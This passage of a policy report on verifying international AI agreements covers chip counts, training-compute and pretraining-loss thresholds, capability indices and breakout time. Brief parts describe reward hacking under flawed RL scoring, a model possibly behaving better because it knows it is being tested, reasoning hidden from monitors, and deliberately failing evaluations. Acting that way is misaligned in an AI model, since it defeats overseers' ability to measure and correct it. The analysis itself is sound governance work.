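Counting total computing power also requires less precision than MIRI's training limit, which a thousand hidden H100s could break. A state would have to hide far more to change the balance with another large state. If the parties care about a hidden addition of 20% to a stock of 2 million H100-equivalents, the cheating state would have to hide 400,000. Satellites can miss sites with fewer than about 10,000 H100s, so it would have to build and supply at least 40 such sites without anyone noticing the purchases, power lines or staff. Each additional site would make it more likely that an inspector or whistleblower exposes the violation.

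Even a correct count can mislead about how strong a rival is. Google's 5 million H100-equivalents include chips it uses to select advertisements and chips it rents to Anthropic, a competing AI developer, so its own researchers can use only part of the total. China's smuggled chips may also be less useful than their number suggests, since Nvidia will not service them and large clusters break down often. ChinaTalk adds that Huawei's chips may not perform as promised. A million connected chips can train a larger model than a million scattered ones, though the count is the same.

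Inspectors could fill some of these gaps by recording where the large clusters are and how their chips are connected. They would still not learn how good a rival's researchers are or what its latest model can do. A state with half as many chips as its rival might be ahead because of a secret discovery.

### Objections to a ceiling

Most AI chips do ordinary work, so a limit on all of them would also restrict hospitals, search engines and online shops. Vaynman and Volpe make a version of this objection in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from RAND and Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania. They argue that the civilian and military uses of AI are so entangled that monitoring would expose both economic and military secrets. They propose instead that leading states and companies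 form a cartel with common standards, such as distinct hardware or watermarks, that make military AI recognisable. Companies would join to keep access to government contracts and rich markets.

Distinct hardware could also help a chip count, but labelling chips by their use would not ease a race by itself. An online shop's chips can usually be switched to training models at any time, so a country that wanted a reserve of computing power would have an obvious way to build one if civilian chips were exempt. Exemptions make more sense for hardware that would take a long time to convert, such as inference-only chips or clusters with slow links between them. An equal cap on additions also restricts civilian users less than a freeze, because they can keep expanding.

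The same number of chips also does more each year as chips and algorithms improve. Better chips are easy to account for if the limit is measured in H100-equivalents. Broadcom's TPU shipments rose about 65% by number in the third quarter of 2026 but doubled in computing power, and a limit on the number of chips would have missed the difference. Better algorithms are harder to account for because they don't show up in any chip count. If new methods spread quickly to both sides, both become more capable but the balance between them stays about the same. The danger is that one side keeps a method to itself, although a limit on its stock of chips would still reduce how much it could do with that method.

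The objection most likely to sink an agreement is that a ceiling or ratio could freeze the leader's advantage. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, written shortly after the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI had called for slower development, Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that China will not accept an agreement on the pace of AI that leaves it permanently in second place. They propose that the United States be prepared to threaten to throttle China's AI development, and use that threat to obtain an agreement that binds both countries.

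Such a threat could work because an agreement that lets China catch up slowly looks attractive if the alternative is to fall further behind. By ChinaTalk's count, about two thirds of the computing power available to China comes from foreign chips that it has bought, smuggled or rented. Domestic production could not quickly replace them. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) projects that Huawei will produce about 25 times less computing power than Nvidia, and Epoch AI thinks Huawei's output could fall to around 1% of Nvidia's by 2028 without access to foreign memory.

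But throttling also makes the count less accurate. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power smuggled into China tripled from 159,000 H100-equivalents in 2024 to 480,000 in 2025, and attributes part of the rise to tighter export controls. Chinese companies that cannot buy chips openly have more reason to buy from smugglers, and their government has more reason to pay for domestic factories. Prolonged throttling could therefore leave the United States unable to estimate how much computing power China has. The threat of throttling is more useful for backing an offer with a deadline, under which China would receive declared, traceable chips in return for inspections.

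This favours the equal cap on additions over a fixed ratio. The United States would keep its lead for more than a decade at the rates in the example, and China could see it shrinking. American officials would dislike helping a rival to catch up, and Chinese officials would dislike having to trust that the cap would survive several American elections.

### Sabotage in place of a treaty

Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that states need to sign an agreement. They describe a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If a state makes an aggressive bid for dominance through AI, its rivals sabotage the project. They might start with covert cyberattacks that spoil training runs and escalate, in the extreme case, to bombing data centres. Because AI projects are relatively easy to sabotage, a state gains little from racing ahead.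 Hendrycks and colleagues believe the leading AI powers are already in this position.

Unlike a treaty, the arrangement doesn't require anyone to trust a signature or agree on a ratio, but each side still has to know what the other is doing. Hendrycks and colleagues want data centres to be transparent, states to make clear in advance how they would escalate, and builders to place AI sites far from cities. They also want governments to know reliably where high-end chips are, though mainly to keep them from terrorists and other rogue actors.

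A mistake does more harm under this system than under a treaty. Treaty inspectors who find 200,000 unexplained chips can demand a visit, but a state that relies on sabotage may have to decide whether to attack, and it cannot tell from a chip count alone whether its rival is making a bid for dominance or opening a new cloud service.

The threat of sabotage also gives states a reason to hide their AI facilities. Mueller, in the RAND and Perry World House collection, lists concealing and hardening these facilities as ways to protect them from attack. A government that followed this advice would scatter its chips and bury its data centres, which would make the chips much harder to count. Mueller also points out that the victim of a covert attack may not be able to identify the attacker, which weakens any threat of retaliation.

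Kreps, in the same collection, questions whether slowing down is safe. Kreps sees danger in the period before artificial general intelligence (AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of tasks), when governments do not know how far their rivals have got and may miscalculate. A faster and more open race would shorten this period, while a ceiling on chips could lengthen it by years.

Brundage's paper argues the opposite. Companies under competitive pressure already cut corners on safety and security, and the consequences get worse as systems become more capable. The collection's editors observe that the dispute depends partly on whether competition makes states less open. That seems likely, because a state in a close race has more secrets worth keeping. Much of what Kreps hopes to gain comes from openness. Mutual chip counts would provide some of that openness without the extra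 speed of a race, though they would do less to reduce uncertainty about the models themselves.

How much this matters depends on how dangerous it would be to come second. Fearon thinks that even a state far ahead in AI could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival, since it could never be sure of destroying every nuclear weapon first or stopping those that remained. Leaders who believed this could accept an unequal limit more easily. But Mueller warns that a government may attack anyway if it wrongly expects its rival to gain a perfect first strike. Inspectors can correct an exaggerated estimate of how many chips the rival has, but they would have to test its newest model to correct an exaggerated estimate of what that model can do.

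## Choosing a training compute threshold when the aims differ

Many proposals set a threshold for training compute, measured in FLOP, because it applies to the stage between acquiring chips and having a finished model. A limit on the chip stock doesn't stop anyone from training a dangerous model on the chips they already have, and a test of a finished model comes after someone has built it. The right threshold depends on the aim, and it changes as training methods improve.

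### Why so many proposals settle on training compute

Developers can estimate training compute before a run starts. For most language models the estimate is

C ≈ 6ND

where C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters (another word for weights) and D is the number of tokens, the words or word fragments in the training text. The 6 comes from counting operations. To predict one token, the chips multiply each parameter by another number and add up the results, which takes about two FLOP per parameter. Working out how to change the parameters takes about four more.

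Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, roughly the scale of Meta's Llama 3 70B, takes 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. That is about six times the limit in MIRI's proposed agreement and 63% of the 10^25 FLOP threshold in European law.

An agreement has to define which parameters count. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses only about 37 billion of them for any one token. It was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the formula gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP if only the parameters in use count and 6 × 10^25 if all of them do. Only the larger figure exceeds the European threshold. The smaller figure is correct, because parameters that aren't used for a token add no computation.

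Inspectors can check a developer's estimate of training compute against the hardware, because the number of chips, their speed and their running time set an upper limit on the computation they did. The largest runs need so many chips that a developer would struggle to hide them.

Training compute also roughly tracks what a model can do. With the same methods, a developer who uses more compute can train a larger model on more text, and it usually performs better. Compute is a much weaker guide when comparing developers who use different methods. DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, which Scher and colleagues count among the near-frontier models of 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 and 5 × 10^24 FLOP to train, while Grok 4 took about a hundred times as much.

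### The thresholds so far

In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order that required companies to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP to the US government, along with the results of their safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower. The order was meant to warn officials about models that might help people make weapons or carry out cyberattacks, or that might evade human control. It banned nothing, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

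A draft treaty from the same year went much further. It proposed a global compute cap, which would have banned developing AI systems above a threshold the parties would agree on, and a commitment to avoid an AI arms race.

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, sets a threshold of 10^25 FLOP. The law presumes that a general-purpose model above this threshold poses a "systemic risk", and its developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. A developer can argue that its model doesn't pose such a risk, and the Commission can add models below the threshold or change the threshold itself. The developers' duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. The threshold identifies which models need this scrutiny, chiefly to guard against misuse and loss of control.

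State laws have kept the American figure. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act use 10^26 FLOP to define a frontier model, according to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心's article *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

### What a threshold means for each aim

For preventing misuse, the threshold determines which models to test before release. It makes sense to set it low, because a threshold that is too high lets dangerous models reach the public untested, while one that is too low wastes inspectors' time on harmless models. That extra work is manageable, since a well-staffed agency could have tested all of the 50 to 100 models that had passed 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. Even a low threshold, however, will miss small models that people have adapted for a single harmful purpose.

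An agreement meant to prevent loss of control can use a compute threshold to limit AI development. A ban at 10^24 FLOP would have prevented all of those models, including many that people find useful. Supporters of a ban accept this loss because mistakenly allowing even one dangerous model could do irreversible harm.

If the aim is to limit racing, a training compute threshold is only a weak measure of countries' relative strength, because their largest runs can be the same size even if one country has ten times as many chips. A common limit could still remove one reason to hurry, the fear that the other side is about to finish a much larger run.

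Because of these differences, it is a mistake to settle a disagreement by choosing a number in the middle. If one side wants tests from 10^24 FLOP and the other will accept a ban only from 10^26, it would be better to require tests above the lower number and ban models above the higher one. A ban at 10^25 would satisfy neither side, because models between 10^24 and 10^25 would go untested and the second side would lose the models between 10^25 and 10^26 that it wanted to keep.

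### How a fixed threshold erodes

Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute. This is algorithmic progress, and it comes from better model designs, better data and better training methods. Ho and colleagues estimate in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025) that it cuts the compute needed for a given capability about sixfold each year. If g is the yearly gain and a capability needs C₀ FLOP on the day the parties sign, then after t years it needs

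C(t) = C₀ / g^t

The table starts from a capability that needs 10^26 FLOP at signing. It also includes the slower, threefold rate that Scher and colleagues cite.

| Years after signing | FLOP needed at a threefold yearly gain | FLOP needed at a sixfold yearly gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.7 × 10^25 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^23 |

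At the faster rate, the compute needed to reach the dangerous capability is below the European threshold after 16 months and below MIRI's limit after about two years and seven months. After three years of sixfold annual gains, a permitted run of 10^24 FLOP would produce a model that would have needed 2.2 × 10^26 FLOP at signing, or nearly half the compute of Grok 4.

The estimates are for a world in which developers are free to train ever larger models. A ban would probably slow these gains, because researchers could no longer test their ideas in large experiments or improve small models by training them on the answers of new large ones. They could still train small models on the answers of existing large models.

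Some frontier models fall below the well-known training compute threshold of 10^26 FLOP. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took less than that to train, including some that advanced the frontier. A rule at 10^26 FLOP therefore covers Grok 4, released in 2025, but misses many newer and more capable models.

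backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a thread on the web forum LessWrong, relays a clarification that the figure includes reinforcement learning, so Anthropic has not simply left part of the training out of the count. backslashN calls the disclosure bad news for agreements that rely on verifying compute. Another participant replies that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's largest models to exceed 10^26, and guesses that the Fable models did. If so, compute still separates the very strongest models from the rest, but by a factor of a few rather than a factor of a hundred.

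Anthropic says it trained most of this year's Claude models with less than 10^26 FLOPs, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report. Co-founder Sam McCandlish concludes that a legal threshold of 10^26 alone will miss some strong models, and says it had already left the Hugging Face incident outside the rules. Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 for large developers since June 2026. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most competitors, because the company believes it trains models more efficiently than they do.

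According to 机器之心, Kaplan goes further and thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10^26 FLOP in a single run, even if nothing limited the pace of its research. Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, but much of it now goes into experiments, reinforcement learning and producing training data. This is another reason an agreement against racing should count the whole stock of chips and not just the largest run.

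### Lowering the threshold and limiting research

The simplest remedy is to lower the threshold as methods improve. Anthropic's proposed cut from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP would offset about 15 months of progress at the sixfold rate, or 25 months at the threefold rate. The parties could agree on a schedule of cuts in advance to avoid negotiating every year, but they would have to guess the rate of progress. After three years, the two rates in the table would lead to thresholds that differ by a factor of eight.

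A falling threshold also eventually covers ordinary research. If it starts at 10^25 and falls sixfold a year, it is 4.6 × 10^22 after three years, which is about a month's work for 16 H100 chips. Inspectors would then have to deal with universities and small companies worldwide, and cheating would take very little hardware.

Slowing the erosion itself is the purpose of limits on research, which are part of MIRI's agreement. Suppose the parties set the threshold a hundred times below the compute that a dangerous model needs at signing. The time until algorithmic progress uses up that margin is ln(100) / ln(g):

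- At a sixfold yearly gain it lasts 2.6 years.
- At a threefold gain it lasts 4.2 years.
- If research limits reduced the gain to 1.5 times a year, it would last more than 11 years.

So even an imperfect limit on research could prolong the agreement more than another large cut in the threshold would. But the limit would be hard to verify, because a better training method may be a few pages of code, and the people who wrote it can carry it to another country in their heads.

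A cap on the compute that companies use to improve AI would avoid some of this difficulty. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, propose a definition of what such a cap should cover. They want to prevent companies from avoiding the cap by relabeling their work, and they would rather count some harmless projects than miss ones that speed up AI. The simplest definition would cover everything an AI company does, but theirs exempts some work, including narrow safety research and narrow product development. They are willing to drop those exemptions if judging which work qualifies proves too hard.

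Such a cap would limit the experiments that lead to better algorithms as well as the final training run. It would work best where a regulator can read a company's records. Between rival states, inspectors would need to know the purpose of each computing job, and the host would have a strong incentive to describe a training experiment as safety research. An agreement between rivals would probably need the simplest definition or one close to it.

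### Counting reinforcement learning and inference

A threshold also becomes less effective if the rule omits part of the training compute. The 6ND formula covers pretraining, in which each token passes through the model once to make a prediction and once more to adjust the weights. In reinforcement learning, the model also generates the attempts it trains on, which takes about 2N FLOP per token in addition to the 6N for training.

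Suppose the 70-billion-parameter model writes 8 trillion tokens of attempts after pretraining and its developer trains it on all of them. The compute adds up like this:

| Work | FLOP | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 6.3 × 10^24 | 6.3 × 10^24 |
| Training on the attempts | 3.4 × 10^24 | 9.7 × 10^24 |
| Writing the attempts | 1.1 × 10^24 | 1.08 × 10^25 |

The model crosses a training compute threshold of 10^25 only if the rule counts the compute used to write the attempts. If the rule leaves that compute out, a developer near the limit could also increase the uncounted share by having the model write many attempts and training on only the best few. California's law already counts compute used for reinforcement learning and later modifications.

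Two other uses of inference are harder to handle. A developer can train a small model on a large model's answers, giving it abilities that came from someone else's compute. Counting the FLOP used to generate those answers captures only a little of that compute, because training the large model may have taken a thousand times more. Many models also perform better if they produce more text while working on a problem. No limit on training can account for this, because whoever runs the model uses the extra compute after training.

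### The proposal to limit pretraining loss

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a different measure. His article *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that AI developers should compare their models by pretraining loss and use it in shared safety standards. The article includes loss figures that AI companies normally keep secret.

Loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen before. It is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each correct next token, averaged over a long text, and is also called log-perplexity. A model that always gave the correct token a 50% chance would have a loss of about 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, equivalent to choosing between two equally likely options.

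Pachocki argues that large new abilities mainly come from better prediction, so loss can indicate a new ability before anyone has thought of a test for it. Loss combines many abilities in a single number, does not reach a maximum score as ordinary benchmarks do, and is available before reinforcement learning begins. It also falls when methods improve, even if compute stays the same, so better pretraining would not weaken a limit on loss as it weakens a FLOP threshold.

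Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, quotes the central proposal, under which developers would commit to "common limits" based on perplexity and other measurements. They would not cross a limit until they had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. One possible milestone is a successor to today's monitoring of a model's written reasoning. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, but does not know what they will be.

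OpenAI might reach that range soon. Its best internal model in November 2026 had a loss of 0.732, against 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra, according to 机器之心. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis of the figures for METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, Cotra and Denain (2026) found that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. The loss would fall from 0.732 to 0.70 in about two and a half months at the faster rate, or about a year and a half at the slower one.

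The faster rate is based on less than a year of data. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the test text is also small and comes from OpenAI's own code, but doubts that the shape of the curve is a measurement error.

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman want AI companies to agree on such limits, with safeguards in place before each step up.

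A limit on pretraining loss would suit loss of control better than the other aims, because a developer can monitor the loss and stop training before it reaches the limit. For misuse, the loss is a poor guide to what the finished model will do for a criminal. In a race, disclosing the figures might matter more than limiting them. Pachocki acknowledges that the figures give competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position. States that fear each other's secret progress could want that clearer picture, if they could trust the figures.

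Losses per token need converting before they can be compared between companies. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's do, which lowers the loss per token. For example, two equally good models might each have a total loss of 1,300 on a 1,000-word text. If one splits the text into 1,300 tokens and the other into 1,950, their losses per token are 1.0 and 0.67. The second model looks much stronger, even though their loss per word is the same. Measuring loss per word or per character on a common text would solve this, provided neither company had trained on the text.

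### Kaplan's objections

Kaplan answered on 4 December 2026 by publishing Anthropic's own loss figures. Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks to using it as a limit. The most serious is that it doesn't reflect anything developers do after pretraining. The table gives some of Kaplan's figures, as reported by 机器之心. The capability score is Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks.

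| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

*Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) explains that the two companies' losses are not comparable, because each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units. Among OpenAI's models, the score rises by 22 points from GPT-4o to o3 with almost no change in loss, and reinforcement learning produced much of that gain. A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scores 12 points higher.

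OpenAI's longer record supports Kaplan. Mowshowitz finds little difference in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. A limit set in 2023 just below GPT-4's loss would therefore have allowed most of the progress OpenAI made until late 2025.

A faster fall in loss has also not always come with a matching rise in measured ability. OpenAI's loss began to fall much faster in 2026, but two capability indices show no similar jump. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news article, reports METR's tentative explanation that models also differ in how much they gain from writing more text as they work, and that the indices don't limit how much they write.

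Kaplan's second objection is that developers could easily make their loss look worse than it is. They could change how the learning rate falls at the end of pretraining, add other training objectives, or let the test text differ in format from what the model expects. These changes need not make the finished model less capable, and customers don't pay for a low loss. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, gives the extreme example of a model that never writes the letter Z. Its perplexity is infinite because it assigns some correct tokens zero probability, but it could be as capable as any other model. Understating compute is harder, since the developer has to account for chips that inspectors can count.

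The third objection is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards smaller models with much more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is riskier. Anthropic uses thousands of training tasks in reinforcement learning. If even one task has flawed scoring, intense training can teach the model to aim for high scores instead of doing what people want.

As evidence, Kaplan compares four Claude models that went through the same later training. In automated tests for behaviour that conflicts with their developers' intentions, the smallest model, Haiku 5.5, scored 3.19, Sonnet 5.5 scored 3.10, Opus 5.5 scored 2.79 and Fable 5.2 scored 2.67. Lower scores are better, so the models with stronger pretraining behaved better. Four models are thin evidence, and Kaplan calls the result preliminary. Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness of being tested, so it may have behaved better only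 for that reason.

OpenAI reasonably answers that models with better pretraining can solve more problems without writing down their reasoning, which leaves monitors with less to read. Kaplan accepts this but expects AI monitors to improve as well. Neither side has shown which risk is larger.

Ivanov estimates how much a limit on perplexity would slow progress. The study covers 19 reasoning models with public weights, released between January 2025 and July 2026, and uses each model's perplexity and release date to predict its score on the Epoch Capabilities Index. At a fixed perplexity, the score rose by 6.9 points a year, which is 52% of the 13.3 points a year gained by the best open models (95% range 35% to 75%). If the same held under an agreement, the limit would roughly halve the speed of progress, and the best score would rise by about 14 points over two years instead of 27.

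Ivanov doubts that the result is sure to carry over to the leading companies' private models. The result may also overstate how well the limit would work, because companies that could no longer improve pretraining would put more effort into everything else. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, relays Anthropic's worry that companies waiting at the limit could spend the time finding better training methods. Zach Stein-Perlman argues in a comment on Davidmanheim's post that better algorithms would keep accumulating under the limit, and that the slowdown would probably end suddenly if China stole them. A FLOP threshold has the same weakness, because algorithms could keep improving under it.

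### Capability indices

Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add a measure of the finished model. The Epoch Capabilities Index is one candidate. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes how the index puts many benchmarks on one scale using item response theory, a method also common in school testing. In a standard version of the method, a model with ability θ has an expected score of 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))) on a benchmark of difficulty b, where a is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. If ability equals difficulty, the expected score is 50%. A computer finds the values of θ, a and b that best fit the known results, so not every model needs a score on every benchmark.

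Such an index includes the gains from reinforcement learning, and algorithmic progress doesn't weaken it the way it weakens a FLOP limit. Kaplan also thinks it is harder to cheat, because a developer would have to sell a worse product or lie about the results. That argument fits public models better than secret ones, because a state laboratory has no customers and could train its model to fail tests the model recognised.

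An index also can't prevent a model from being created, because the model has to exist before it can be scored. No one can reliably forecast the exact score before training, so a limit would need a safety margin. The tests need constant renewal, and according to *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), the abilities that matter for AI research are becoming harder to measure. Companies may also use different scales. Anthropic adds hundreds of mostly private benchmarks, so its scores don't match Epoch AI's public ones.

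The strongest models may be ones that companies haven't released. By Anthropic's measure, its best public model scored 179.4 in late 2026 and its best internal model scored 186.3. Kaplan therefore wants independent evaluators to work inside AI companies with access similar to that of staff. Kaplan also proposes recording how much AI is speeding up AI research and testing whether models can evade monitoring. American companies may accept such evaluators from an organisation they trust, but China and the United States would find it much harder to accept them from each other.

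| Measure | When inspectors can first check it | Includes reinforcement learning? | Easiest way to cheat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Before the run | Yes, if the rule counts it | Hide chips or leave work off the record |
| Pretraining loss | During pretraining | No | Make the model's predictions look worse |
| Capability index | After training | Yes | Make the model fail tests on purpose |

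### When a threshold is a sound compromise

Training compute is the only one of these measures that inspectors can check before a model exists, so it is the best trigger for closer examination. Inspectors would visit the site of any run above the threshold, where they could measure loss during pretraining and then test the finished model. If compute proved a poor guide to that model's danger, these checks could correct the mistake. Models below the threshold would not get these checks, so the threshold should be low.

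The threshold should also reflect how quickly the parties can change it. If they think a dangerous model needs 10^26 FLOP today and that it will take two years to agree and enforce a new number, the sixfold annual rate implies a threshold of no more than 2.8 × 10^24 FLOP. If their estimate of the compute needed might also be ten times too high, the threshold should be 2.8 × 10^23. With five years between revisions, it would have to be about 1.3 × 10^22 even without that margin for error, and the rule would cover a large amount of harmless research. In that case the parties should let a technical body revise the threshold, or rely on something else.

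For a ban, the threshold also has to stay above the amount of training compute a hidden cluster could supply in a useful time, because inspectors cannot enforce a lower one. Once algorithmic progress makes training runs below that amount dangerous, lowering the threshold adds little protection. Limits on research could delay this.

A ban fixed permanently at 10^26 FLOP would serve none of the aims well. It would already allow most of the 2026 Claude models, including some at the frontier. Within three years, at the sixfold annual rate, it would also allow a model equal to one that needs 2 × 10^28 FLOP today. Criminals could use smaller models, a careless company could lose control of a permitted one, and two rival states could keep racing with more experiments and more chips.

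## Comparing agreements by breakout time

A training threshold defines what a state may not do, but the other parties also need to know how quickly the state could do it. Nuclear negotiators call this breakout time, meaning the time a state would need, after deciding to build a bomb, to produce enough weapons-grade uranium or plutonium for one.

Before the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, American officials put Iran's breakout time at two to three months. The deal aimed to raise it to at least a year. Iran cut its installed centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, from about 19,000 to about 6,000, and gave up nearly all of its enriched uranium. Negotiators could convert both concessions into months of breakout time, because fewer centrifuges enrich uranium more slowly and a smaller stock leaves more enrichment to do.

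Breakout time can also be calculated for AI, but the drafters first have to say which outcome they forbid. That outcome is a harmful use of a model if the aim is to prevent misuse, the existence of a dangerous model if the aim is to prevent loss of control, and a decisive lead over the other side if the aim is to prevent racing.

### The formula and some worked times

For an outcome that depends on computing:

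breakout time = set-up time + C / (N × p × u)

C is the compute needed in FLOP, N is the number of chips, p is the peak speed of each chip in FLOP per second, and u is utilisation, the share of that peak the chips reach in practice. Set-up time covers everything that has to happen before the computing starts, such as moving chips, laying cables or putting up a building.

The table assumes a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second, roughly that of an H100 in a 16-bit number format, with 50% utilisation and no set-up time. Scher and colleagues assume the 8-bit format, in which the chip is twice as fast, so their times for the same clusters are half as long. The last column shows the effect of a sixfold gain in efficiency, about as much as developers now achieve in a year.

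| Chips | 10^24 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP | Same capability as 10^26 after a sixfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 4 years | 396 years | 66 years |
| 1,000 | 23 days | 6.3 years | 1.1 years |
| 10,000 | 2.3 days | 231 days | 39 days |
| 100,000 | 5.6 hours | 23 days | 3.9 days |
| 500,000 | 67 minutes | 4.6 days | 19 hours |

Sixteen chips would also need about 14 days to perform 10^22 FLOP, the level at which MIRI's agreement starts to require permission. The shortest times in the table are optimistic for a cheating party, since half a million chips rarely work smoothly on one job. Inspectors should still plan with those times, because a real run could only take longer.

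Set-up time can matter more than the number of chips. According to *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026), the fastest any frontier data centre has been built so far is about four months, and the fastest one planned at gigawatt scale will take 12. A state with 100,000 chips but no data centre to run them in would therefore need nearly five months to reach 10^26 FLOP, and having ten times as many chips would shorten that by only three weeks.

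### The time to detect and the time to respond

An agreement can prevent the forbidden outcome only if

breakout time > detection time + response time

Responding to cheating involves several steps before the final one of sabotage or sanctions. As Gan notes, a 1989 American assessment of verifying START, the nuclear treaty then under negotiation with the Soviet Union, distinguished between collecting information, judging whether the cheating mattered strategically, and having countermeasures ready in time. The parties to an AI agreement would have to complete all these steps before the breakout ended.

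Detection could be quick at a declared data centre. In simulations, the power meter described earlier caught most disguised training runs within a day. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes that inspectors work beside the staff of AI companies and data centres, question them and examine the hardware by hand. It argues that this would make an unapproved run extremely difficult to hide.

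Hidden sites are much harder to assess. No international AI agreement of this kind has existed, so nobody has been able to measure how long it takes to find a secret project that breaks one. The available figures come from models and personal judgements. In Gan's main example, monitoring produces a finding about a continuing breach every 31 months on average, which is just often enough to make cheating not worthwhile for a country that needs 12 months to catch up.

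The same monitoring would have only about a 22% chance of producing a finding within the 231 days that a 10^26 FLOP run would take on 10,000 hidden chips. If governments need a month to respond, the finding has to come in the first 201 days, and the chance falls to 19%. Raising that chance to 90% would require a finding about every three months, which would take 11 times as much monitoring.

With 100,000 chips, the run takes 23 days. That is less than the month governments need to respond, so even instant detection would come too late. Inspectors would have to find the chips before the run began.

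Slow detection may also encourage more attempts. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) models a world in which AI makes it easier to build nuclear weapons in secret. In its middle scenario, the chance of undetected proliferation within ten years rises from about 23% to 30% if states take advantage of lagging detection. A very large investment in detectors lowers it to 12%. In the most extreme scenario, the same investment lowers the chance only from 76% to 59%, and restricting the dangerous tools works better than looking for the people using them. An AI agreement could also face this problem if training methods improved faster than inspection methods.

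### What breakout time shows for each aim

For misuse, breakout time is close to zero once an attacker has the weights. GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed 15.4 hours to break into the British test network, and an attacker with a suitable model and a few chips would need little preparation. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) presents a scheme for assessing who might misuse a model with public weights. It sorts attackers partly by how long they pursue a harmful goal, including preparation. Because AI may speed up attacks, its shortest categories are less than a day and one to seven days.

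A biological attack would take longer, since someone has to do the laboratory work. Police and health authorities could use those weeks, but inspectors of AI companies would learn nothing new during that time. The safeguards in an agreement against misuse therefore have to work before the weights get out. A long breakout time for training a new model does not protect against misuse of an old one that is dangerous enough.

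The formula suits loss of control better, provided the dangerous model does not exist yet. Suppose a country has 10 million H100-equivalents and inspectors miss 5% of them. The missing 500,000 chips hardly matter for judging the balance of power between two countries, but they could finish a 10^26 FLOP training run in under five days, too fast for most governments to respond. A hidden stock of that size is realistic, since Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggling into China is even larger.

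For racing, C is hard to specify because a lead depends on what both sides do. Gan instead calculates how long a country would need to overtake a rival that had stopped. In the example, two countries pause AI development when the follower is six months behind. If the follower secretly resumes on the first day, it needs 12 months to catch up, twice its original lag, because it had been getting 81% of its progress from the leader's advances and has fewer of them left to adopt as the gap closes.

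Both countries keep adding chips during the pause, so a later breakout goes faster:

| Months into the pause | Time the follower needs to catch up |
|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months |
| 12 | 8.6 months |
| 24 | 5.7 months |

Neither country's best model has improved in the meantime, so comparing models would give no warning. Inspectors who can find a breach within ten months would be fast enough at the start of this pause but too slow a year later.

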